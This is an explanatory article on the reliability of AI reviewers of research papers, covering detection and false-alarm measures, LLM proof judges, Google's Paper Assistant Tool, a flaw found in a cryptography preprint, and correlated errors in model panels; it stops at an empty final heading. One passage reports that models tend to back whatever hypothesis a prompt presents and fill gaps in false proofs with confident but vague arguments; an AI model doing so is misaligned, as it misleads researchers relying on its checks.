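# Can ensembles, verification tools and formal proofs make AI research reviewers reliable?

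## What AI research reviewers do and how their errors are measured

An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or inside a larger program, that reads a research paper and reports errors in it or gives a verdict on it. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and produce text. Their use in peer review, the checking of papers by other researchers before publication, has spread quickly. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, a company that detects machine-written text, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for one large AI conference in 2026 from start to finish, although the conference's rules forbade it. The paper also reports that submissions to that conference and two other large AI conferences rose from about 17,000 in 2020 to about 45,000 in 2025.

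AI reviewers write plausible reviews but still miss subtle errors. These misses matter most in theoretical claims, where one wrong step in a proof can invalidate the main theorem. Human referees miss errors too: *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), an early test by Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah, cites several controlled experiments in which referees frequently failed to catch flaws in papers. Developers have tried running a model many times, combining different models, adding tools that compute and look things up, and translating the mathematics into Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Judging whether these methods help requires knowing what a single unaided model catches, which depends heavily on how one counts.

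### Reviewing, searching and grading

An AI reviewer is nearly always given the manuscript itself, as a PDF or as LaTeX (the source code from which mathematicians typeset their papers), plus an instruction. If asked for a review, it writes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and a score, as a conference referee would. If asked for errors, it returns a list, usually with a location and an explanation for each item. A model that grades a proof is called an LLM (large language model) judge, and it returns a verdict or a mark.

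These jobs overlap less than one might expect. A model asked for a full review also has to comment on novelty, clarity and missing experiments, and it hasn't been told to check individual equations. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 55 manuscripts with 145 planted errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when also told to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the text against the figures. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023. It found the planted error in 7 of Liu and Shah's 13 short papers when told to look for errors, but Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, note that it struggled with the same papers when told simply to review them.

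### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an AI reviewer reads papers that contain 50 real errors and reports 80 problems. It then gives a pass-or-fail verdict on each of 100 proofs, 40 of which contain a fatal error. All the counts below are invented.

| Measure | What it counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | Real errors that the reviewer reports | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| False alarms | Reports that are not errors | 60 of 80 | 75% |
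| False acceptance | Fatally flawed proofs that it passes | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| False rejection | Valid proofs that it fails | 6 of 60 | 10% |

Researchers often give precision, the share of reports that are right (here 25%), instead of false alarms. Neither measure in a pair means much alone, because a reviewer that flags every line has a perfect detection rate, and one that rejects every proof never accepts a bad one.

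The share of accepted proofs that are valid can be mistaken for a false acceptance rate, but it also depends on how many of the submitted proofs are flawed. The invented reviewer passes 12 flawed proofs and 54 valid ones, so 82% of the proofs it accepts are valid. If the same reviewer, with the same error rates, is given 100 proofs of which 90 are flawed, it passes 27 flawed proofs and 9 valid ones, and only 25% of the proofs it accepts are valid.

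### Why a wrong theorem can read well

Unlike a wrong number in an abstract, which usually contradicts one of the paper's tables, a subtle error in a theoretical claim may not contradict anything else in the paper.

A theorem that loses one of its hypotheses can become false and still read like a line from a textbook. For example, if a sequence of continuous functions converges uniformly (at a common rate everywhere), its limit is continuous. Without the word "uniformly", the statement is false. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions xⁿ converge to a function that is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it equals 1. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) gives this confusion as an example of the fatal gaps in otherwise plausible proofs by language models.

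A proof can also use an inequality in the wrong direction. For a convex function φ, Jensen's inequality is φ(E[X]) ≤ E[φ(X)], where E is the average. This gives a lower bound on E[φ(X)], so a proof that cites it for an upper bound has it backwards, even if all the later algebra is correct. A cited lemma can also be weaker than the proof needs. For example, a lemma may guarantee that an error estimate holds with 99% probability for any one fixed model, while the proof applies it to 1,000 models at once, where about ten of the estimates could be expected to fail. To catch this, a reviewer has to check exactly what the lemma guarantees.

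Good prose and tidy notation make all of these errors harder to see. Gonzalez and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were weak (about 0.16) and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency, so this explains only part of the problem. Missing text may be harder to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Seven of them, all deletions, were missed by every system tested. A missing assumption in a mathematical proof poses the same difficulty, because there is no wrong sentence to find.

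### Planted errors and real ones

One way to measure how well reviewers detect errors is to insert known errors into papers. For *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 rewrite passages of papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference so that a central claim no longer held. They filtered out trivial edits and kept 713 pairs of paper and error. The tested models then ranked passages by how likely they were to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage in its top ten 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time.

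Planting errors in papers provides a clear answer key and as many errors as one wants, but it tends to make the errors too easy to find. The rest of the paper was written without the planted error and often contradicts it, whereas an author who believes a false lemma writes the whole paper to agree with it. The wording can also reveal a planted error. In *Beyond Imitation*, a study from the company Sakana AI, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people read 50 machine-made contradictions, and the readers rated 34% as not fitting the neighbouring sentences. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) puts four errors in each altered paper, so a blatant one may draw attention away from a subtle one.

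The other way is to collect errors that authors have admitted. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers withdrawn from a preprint server because of critical errors. They removed papers whose withdrawal note did not say what was wrong or whose error could not be detected from the manuscript. The remaining 1,225 papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, make up the WithdrarXiv-Check dataset. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from spring 2025, identified the admitted error in 48–51% of the test papers when allowed up to five reports.

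Real errors are the kind reviewers need to catch, but the record of them is poor. It includes only mistakes that someone noticed and admitted, so errors that nobody caught are missing. The notes describing the mistakes are often vague. One in the set mentions a flaw in Lemma 9 without describing it. A paper may also contain errors that its note leaves out, so a correct report can count as a false alarm. Another model usually decides whether a report matches the note, so the score depends on how lenient that model is. o3's hit rate on the PDFs would have been 80.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, but was 50.2% with o3 as judge. Zhang and Abernethy required both judges to agree.

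Teo and colleagues tested one reviewer, built on Claude Sonnet 4, on both kinds of error. It caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that undermined a paper's main claim. On WithdrarXiv-Check it caught 16% of the errors, or 26% when a similar complaint counted as a match. Some of the gap comes from the difference in subject, since the reviewer was designed for machine-learning papers. Even so, a detection rate on planted errors is best read as an optimistic estimate.

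### What an unaided reviewer catches

People still quote the results from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors acknowledged by their authors. The best model, o3, detected 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. The precision figure is probably a little too low, because any reported error outside the 91 known ones counted as false.

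That result is now out of date. Jayaram and colleagues took the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, and a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them (Google's own many-pass tool found 89.7%). The rise from 21.1% to 55.2% is not a direct measure of progress, because the two tests differed. The 21.1% covers all of SPOT, including duplicated figures, on which o3 scored zero even with four attempts. On equation and proof errors, o3 had already reached 62.6% with four attempts. Google's grader was also more lenient than the original because it accepted any logically equivalent description of an error.

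Free-form reviews do much worse than targeted searches. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 papers, each with one planted logical error that altered a finding, a result or a conclusion. A detection counted only if the final review listed the error as a weakness. The ProReviewer program reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify and open questions. Running on a small trained model, Qwen3-8B, it caught 27% of the errors. Three rival programs running on the far larger Qwen3.5-397B caught 15–21%. The misses were mostly inconsistent numbers and reversed causal claims, but in some cases the program had logged the error and then left it out of the review. About a quarter is therefore a fair baseline for ordinary reviews by open models, but it is little evidence of how many errors a leading commercial model finds when told to look for them.

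*SciReview* is a better guide to that. Domain experts planted conceptual errors in research texts written by experts, and the benchmark's designers used several leading models to sort the errors by difficulty. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. Under a rule that voids any run containing a false alarm, its score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 45%. The rule is severe, but it shows that some models find more errors because they flag more text, which the detection rate hides. Litvak's best system, GPT-5.5 in June 2026, caught 71 of the 100 planted errors but made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

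In a study by Kim and colleagues, summarised in the survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review, but its individual criticisms were less often correct.

### What an LLM judge lets through

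A judge has to give a verdict, so a long list of comments can't mask its errors. Gonzalez and colleagues collected more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them and passed 67.7%. Seven models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro's overall pass rate, 74.1%, was close to the experts', but it passed 38.0% of the proofs they had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of those. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest false rejection rate, 12.3%, and still passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs. A more detailed marking scheme did not help GPT-5.2 Pro, whose correlation with the experts was 0.69 under the general scheme and 0.67 under the specific one.

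In *LemmaBench*, Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) tested models on research mathematics. They extracted lemmas from new preprints, added the definitions each one needed, and had each model prove the lemmas and then judge its own proofs. In September 2025, mathematicians examined 44 proofs that the models had accepted, and agreed that 83% of those by GPT-5, 80% by DeepSeek-R1 and 67% by Gemini 2.5 Pro were correct.

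These are shares of accepted proofs, so they depend on how many of the submitted proofs were sound as well as on how strict the judge was. GPT-5 accepted about 30 of its own 240 proofs. If 83% of those 30 were sound, it accepted about five of more than 200 unsound proofs, a false acceptance rate of roughly 2%, provided that it rejected no sound ones. In *QEDBENCH*, where most proofs were sound, GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate of 38% also works out to about 83% of its accepted proofs being sound.

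Peyronnet and colleagues take their result as a sign that LLM judges are reliable. The judges may be reliable enough to rank models, but the result gives little assurance for checking a paper. If a theorem rests on ten lemmas and each has an independent 83% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is about 16%. The later batches have no expert scores yet, and the judges disagree with one another. Of 120 proofs by GPT-5.5 from the April 2026 batch, GPT-5.5 accepted 49, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 therefore disagreed on at least 30 proofs, and one of them must be wrong about each.

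In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) also tested partial marks. They planted errors in 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each marked from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalizes large disagreements most. Two human experts agreed at 0.76. The models, among them Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. In single attempts, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Without the marking scheme and the reference solution, which a referee of a new theorem never has, no model got above 0.53.

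## Many passes by one model: Google's Paper Assistant Tool

The simplest way to catch errors that an AI reviewer missed is to run it again. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model given the same instruction and paper twice can list different problems each time. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which conferences have offered to authors since late 2025, uses extra computation to read a paper repeatedly and in more depth, then merges the results. How much this can help depends on why the model missed an error the first time.

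### What ten passes can find

Suppose a model finds a particular error in 30% of its passes, and the passes are independent. The chance that it misses the error in all ten passes is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the pooled list contains the error about 97% of the time. In general, a report that appears in one pass with probability p appears at least once in k passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| What the model reports | 1 pass | 3 passes | 10 passes | 50 passes |
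|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error it finds 30% of the time | 30% | 66% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| An error it finds 10% of the time | 10% | 27% | 65% | over 99% |
| An error it finds 1% of the time | 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| An error it never finds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A false alarm with a 5% chance per pass | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |

False alarms grow by the same formula. If each pass has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each correct lemma, one pass over a sound paper with 20 lemmas will flag one of them on average. Ten pooled passes will flag about eight.

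One way to limit this is to keep only the problems that at least two of the ten passes report. The chance of reporting the false alarm then drops from 40% to 9%, while the chance of catching the error that a single pass finds 30% of the time drops only from 97% to 85%. But for an error that a single pass finds 10% of the time, the chance of catching it falls from 65% to 26%, and hard-to-see errors like this are the main reason for running ten passes.

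The fourth row of the table shows the serious problem. Repetition helps only with random misses, where the model could have found the error but happened not to. Other misses are systematic, for example because the model doesn't know a fact it needs, or because a false lemma looks so much like a true one that the model accepts it every time.

The detection rate from a single pass doesn't distinguish errors the model missed by chance from errors it always misses. If a model has a 30% chance of finding each of 100 errors on each pass, it finds about 30 in one pass and about 97 in ten. If it always finds the same 30 and never the other 70, ten passes find no more than one. Comparing two passes tells these cases apart, since the two lists would share about nine errors in the first case and all 30 in the second.

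In the 2025 tests on SPOT, a set of published papers with acknowledged errors, Son and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 7.8% of the errors in one pass and 25.9% in at least one of four. Four passes are too few to show whether the misses are random or the model can never find some of the errors. If every error had the same 7.8% chance of being caught in each pass, four passes would catch 27.7%. If the model could never find 40% of the errors and had a 13% chance with each of the rest, four passes would catch 25.6%, which fits just as well. A mistake in a paper on the Manin constant, a number attached to elliptic curves, survived twelve rounds of AI review, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each round had an independent 30% chance of catching it.

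False alarms can be systematic too. STOC's *Experimental Program* set out the terms under which the Symposium on Theory of Computing offered PAT to authors. It warned that the model lacked knowledge of "folklore" results, which specialists know but papers often leave unstated. The model could therefore flag a correct step that relied on one. If it does so in every pass, a vote among passes will confirm the false alarm.

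### How the tool reads a manuscript

Jayaram and colleagues considered two simpler designs before building PAT. The first was to give a model the whole paper in a single call. But a model has to write out a long chain of reasoning to check a difficult proof, and the reasoning needed for a full paper can exceed what one call can hold. The second was to make many independent calls and pool the problems they report. In their example, each pass reports ten problems and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. After ten passes, the author has about 100 reports to check for one expected find. By the formula above, about 35% of the time the critical error isn't among the 100. Independent calls may also all focus on the same few pages.

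PAT first runs a "segmenter", a model call that sorts the paper's pages into groups by theme, such as theory, methods or experiments. Groups can overlap, and the pages in a group need not be consecutive, so a theorem on page 4 and its proof in an appendix can be in the same group. The segmenter then gives each group a computing budget based on how dense and difficult its pages are.

Separate review agents (model runs with their own instructions) each check one group and can refer to the full paper. They use either Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them before answering, or another of Google's in-house pipelines. Last, a synthesis agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to weed out references to papers or theorems that don't exist. The finished review lists errors and suggestions but gives no score or recommendation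 to accept or reject.

This design does more than repeat a pass. A model that spends its whole budget on one lemma can do work that it would never do while skimming 40 pages, so it can find some errors that look systematic under a single call. For example, the argument in a SPOT paper on dual Banach spaces needed certain maps to be "completely contractive", which means that they never increase the size of an element, or of a matrix of any size built from such elements. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted that the maps had this property. PAT constructed a counterexample, which showed that the main theorem's proof fails.

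### The SPOT result

PAT detected 26 of SPOT's 29 equation and proof errors (89.7%), while a single call to the same model detected 16 (55.2%). With so few errors, a standard 95% interval for PAT's detection rate is wide, from about 74% to 96%. A language model did the grading, and one of the paper's authors audited every grade.

The gain of ten errors is large enough to take seriously, but its cause is unclear. Jayaram and colleagues compare PAT only with a single call, not with the pooled lists from several plain calls. If each error had an independent 55.2% chance of being found per call, three calls would find 91% of them, slightly more than PAT found. Real errors differ in difficulty, so three calls would probably find fewer. Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of segmenting and budgeting from the effect of running the model more.

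The argument for PAT's design over plain repetition therefore rests mostly on it raising fewer false alarms. But the paper gives no precision figure for PAT or for the single call, so we can't tell how many wrong reports came with the 26 right ones. PAT could also have found some of the errors online, since SPOT's errors are public in errata and retraction notices and the paper doesn't mention switching off PAT's web search for the test.

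Jayaram and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these authors would have caught their errors with PAT. That assumes each author would have picked the right report from the list and believed it.

### The pilots at STOC and ICML

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered PAT to authors shortly before its November 2025 deadline. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) followed in January 2026. PAT reviewed about 4,500 papers there, taking about half an hour each on average, according to *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues. The two pilots covered over 4,700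 papers in total. Only the authors saw the feedback, not the conferences' referees.

Both pilots ran on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model than the one in the SPOT test, so the 89.7% doesn't describe the tool that these authors used. Jayaram and colleagues give these survey results:

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
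| Found it very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found the paper clearer as a result | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Learned of a theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments | not reported | 31% |

The ICML retrospective, which counts 869 responses, reports that 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, well below the 90.7% in the table. Neither document explains the difference. According to the retrospective, the 35.4% covers only authors whose papers contained theory. Jayaram and colleagues plausibly suggest that ICML's rate is three times STOC's because machine-learning papers are less rigorous.

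Several of the errors were serious. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months" in how the paper applied a known tool, and fixing it changed or added seven or eight pages of technical content. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, reported a subtle but fatal bug in his algorithm, which he fixed in time. Another author learned that the proof of a lemma was invalid, although the lemma itself was a simple fact. PAT also caught many small slips that matter in mathematics, such as missing absolute value signs, reversed inequalities and off-by-one counts.

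These surveys measure how useful authors found the tool, but they can't measure the share of errors it caught, because authors can report only the errors that somebody found. An author who doesn't know that PAT missed a fatal flaw may well be among the 97% who would use it again. Authors also chose whether to answer, and at ICML there was roughly one response for every five papers. Measuring the detection rate would require papers with known errors, or a follow-up on which of the 4,700 papers later turned out to be wrong.

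The survey question about factual feedback comes closest to measuring false alarms. At STOC, 44% of the respondents did not rate the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Authors could tolerate this because they know their own proofs and can often dismiss a wrong objection quickly. A referee who is new to the argument might need hours to dismiss the same objection. The pilots' high satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of how well the tool would work for referees.

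Google has since extended the tool. For NeurIPS 2026, another large AI conference, developers added a comparison with related work and improved the tool's search to reduce invented claims, according to Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*. In September 2026, authors submitting to ICLR, another AI conference, received a version with stronger models. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues still warn in their announcement, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, that the tool may flag correct statements and miss flaws. On October 14, Google opened the system to the public as Deep Review, after pilots on more than 15,000 manuscripts, Buntz (2026) reports in *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*. Pilot users had seen it challenge correct proofs,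 Torres (2026) notes in *No. 030*, a newsletter on AI in science.

### A flaw in a cryptography preprint

The best-documented case of a Gemini reviewer catching an error comes from a related experiment, and involved "SNARGs for NP from LWE", a preprint that Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted in December 2025. A SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument) is a very short proof that a computation gave the claimed result. With one, a phone could hand a heavy computation to a cloud server and check the answer without redoing the work or trusting the server. Cryptographers have long wanted to build SNARGs for all of NP, roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check, from a single standard assumption, learning with errors (LWE). LWE is the assumption that certain systems of linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve, and cryptographers believe it holds even against quantum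 computers. "SNARGs for NP from LWE" claimed to have built them from this assumption alone.

Their construction uses a kind of proof that a verifier can check by reading only a few places in it. The construction computes a short digest, called a shadow, from this proof and some random bits. The preprint's definition required "perfect consistency", meaning that if two valid proofs agree in the places the verifier reads, their shadows must be identical for every choice of the random bits. The construction guaranteed this only with high probability, so the shadows could differ for rare choices of those bits.

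A tiny chance of failure is harmless for most purposes, but here it broke the security proof, which assumed that once the prover had committed to a proof, its shadow was unique. An attacker could search for the rare random bits that cause the failure and use them to forge a proof of a false statement. The definition and the construction were each reasonable, and a reader had to compare them word by word to see that they did not match.

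Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, describe how an internal Google model found the gap. They had the model criticise and revise its own review because, in their experience, simply asking for a proof to be checked produces superficial reviews or invented errors. The model first wrote a review limited to errors and improvements. It then criticised that review, rechecking every derivation and looking for objections without substance, and revised it. After a second round of criticism, which extended to the appendices, it wrote the final review. The instructions also told it to call a proof complete only if it had verified every step, and to tag each gap or unproven assumption.

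Each of these steps starts from the previous step's output, so they aren't independent passes and the formula for repetition doesn't apply. The self-criticism mainly filters out false alarms, and it also makes the model return to the text to support its objections.

Woodruff and colleagues then sent the critique to two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, who reviewed the preprint independently and agreed that the main theorem's proof failed. Guan and Yogev accepted the finding, marked the gap in red in their preprint, and co-wrote the account of the case. The preprint had been revised eight times by September 2026, and the current version is Guan and Yogev (2025), *Micali’s SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*. It does not restore the original claim, because it assumes a special kind of commitment scheme in addition to LWE, and Guan and Yogev can so far build that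 scheme only from strong assumptions.

This is strong evidence that a model can find a subtle and fatal error in specialist work, but much weaker evidence of how often it will. Jain and Jin noted that the output also contained "noise", meaning other, less relevant objections. zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a commentary by a company that audits cryptographic software, points out that neither the model nor the full prompt is public, and asks what the false-positive rate would be on a large sample of papers. According to the commentary, the authors announced the bug only days after the preprint appeared, so they and the first readers had missed the flaw, but it had not yet survived months of expert scrutiny.

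Woodruff and colleagues also describe an error that Gemini found in the proof of a theorem researchers were developing with its help. The theorem concerned a chain of predictors, each of which receives only part of the data, along with the output of earlier predictors. The researchers believed the proof was correct but asked Gemini to look for flaws. Gemini found that the argument compared predictors defined on different sets of features. After the natural repair, a quantity assumed to be bounded could grow quickly along the chain, so the researchers changed the assumptions and proved the theorem again.

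The instruction clearly affects what a model finds. Woodruff and colleagues found that models tend to support whatever hypothesis the prompt presents, and will fill gaps in a false proof with confident but vague arguments. They recommend asking a model to "prove or refute" a statement. A miss caused by the instruction tends to recur in every pass that uses it, but may disappear when the instruction changes, so ten passes with different instructions could find more errors than ten identical passes. In its own audits, zkSecurity has noticed that a second review works better when a different agent or model does it, though the firm doesn't know why.

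### Who should make the decision

Jayaram and colleagues describe four roles for AI in peer review. In Role 1, authors use it, as in the pilots. In Role 2, referees use it to understand a paper, find possible flaws and draft reviews, but remain responsible for what they submit. In Role 3, it writes a full technical review, which a human weighs alongside the other reviews. A variant, Role 3.5, adds a rating. In Role 4, it runs the whole process, including the decision.

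Each step saves more human time and lets a false alarm do more harm. An author can ignore a wrong objection, but a referee in Role 2 has to check it and may end up verifying the AI's review instead of the paper. Referees who hide their use of AI may also defend its wrong objections to protect their authority. In Roles 3 and 4, an invented flaw could affect whether a paper is accepted, and therefore its authors' careers. Jayaram and colleagues also worry that automated reviewers would narrow the range of opinion, that authors would learn to game them, and that human referees would lose their skills. They want people to keep making the decisions for now, because the scientific community is responsible for its own work and it is still unclear where the machine's assessment should end and human judgement begin.

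Jayaram and colleagues don't claim that human decisions are especially reliable. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. The researchers think Role 4 could become reasonable if AI reviewers prove more consistent and precise than human committees. They suggest trying it first on a separate preprint archive, where less is at stake.

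A trial of Role 2 has already begun. In October 2026, the publisher Springer Nature announced that it was testing a prototype assistant for referees that draws on Google's experience with Deep Review (*Springer Nature and Google DeepMind collaborate to enhance the peer review experience*, 2026).

If an author and a referee use the same tool, the referee's run is another pass by the same model. An author who fixes what the tool finds submits a paper whose remaining errors are mostly ones the tool tends to miss. The paper also looks stronger because the obvious mistakes are gone. Running the tool again may catch errors it missed by chance, but not those it misses systematically. The referee has to find those by reading the paper or by using a model that misses different errors.

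## A panel of nine models: how far errors are shared

A second model catches what the first one misses only if the two miss different errors. Developers who put models from several companies on a panel, usually with a majority vote, rely on this difference. The companies use different training data and methods, so their models might make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this by comparing which items each model gets wrong.

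### The jury theorem

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 analysed juries that decide a yes-or-no question by majority. If each juror is right more often than wrong, and the jurors err independently, the jury's accuracy rises towards 100% as it grows.

Take five judges who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are.

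| Judges who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.8⁵ = 32.8% |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0% |
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.5% |
| Three or more | 94.2% |

Judges are independent if one judge's error on an item doesn't change the probability that the others are wrong about it. Suppose instead that all five judges are wrong about one item in ten, and that on the other items each is right 88.9% of the time, independently. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right only 89% of the time, and even a thousand judges who shared those errors could not get past 90%.

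Voting can also reduce accuracy. On items where each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent judges is right 32% of the time.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real models fall short of independence. The panel had nine models from seven companies: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer.

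Kohli recorded each judge's answers as a list of 1s for errors and 0s for right answers, then calculated the correlation between the lists for all 36 pairs of judges. This correlation, φ (phi), is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. On MNLI, the average φ was 0.391. Since the judges were wrong about 32% of the time, this means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 59% of the time.

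A formula from survey statistics converts φ into an effective number of votes. If each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors are independent, their average has variance σ²/k. If every pair of judges has correlation φ, the variance of the average is larger:

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

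n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 9/4.128, or 2.18, so nine judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so no number of judges like these would be worth three independent votes. Five judges are worth 1.96 votes, and the last four add only 0.22. The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, but φ ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. A second method without that assumption gave nearly the same answer, 2.16.

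People's errors are also correlated, but less than models' errors. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. Li, Yu and Li later repeated the estimate with 32 models on the same three kinds of item and found they were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026).

### The panel against its best member

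Kohli compared each panel's majority vote with its best single judge and with a simulation of how the panel would do if its members erred independently. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the task is to pick the better of two answers to a question.

| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
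| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel beats the best single judge on MNLI by only two items in a thousand, a difference that could be due to chance. On the other datasets, the best judge clearly beats the panel, because weaker judges that make the same errors outvote it.

Agreement among all nine judges is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it would be if their errors were independent. They agreed unanimously on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would be wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items.

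Judges may fail together because some items are harder for all of them. Kohli's simulation allows for this by giving the judges higher error rates on items that people disagreed about, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. Difficulty may explain more than that, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on a panel, since the judges fail together either way.

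A better objection is that the "right" label is sometimes debatable, but this can't explain most of the result. On the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the right answers are fixed, they were worth 1.99. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that divided people most, so some of these errors may be defensible readings.

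### Weighting the votes

Kohli tried weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which raised the MNLI panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. That method did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap to independence. Kohli also tried weights chosen to cancel out correlated errors, which closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the AlphaNLI panel less accurate than an unweighted vote.

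Weighting the judges' votes cannot fix the 51 MNLI items that all nine got wrong, because no judge gave the right answer. On roughly 230 other items that the panel got wrong, at least one judge was right but was outvoted. Fixing those would require giving more weight to the judges who are right on each item, and a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right on a particular item.

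Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs from the same company had a φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

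### Why better models share more errors

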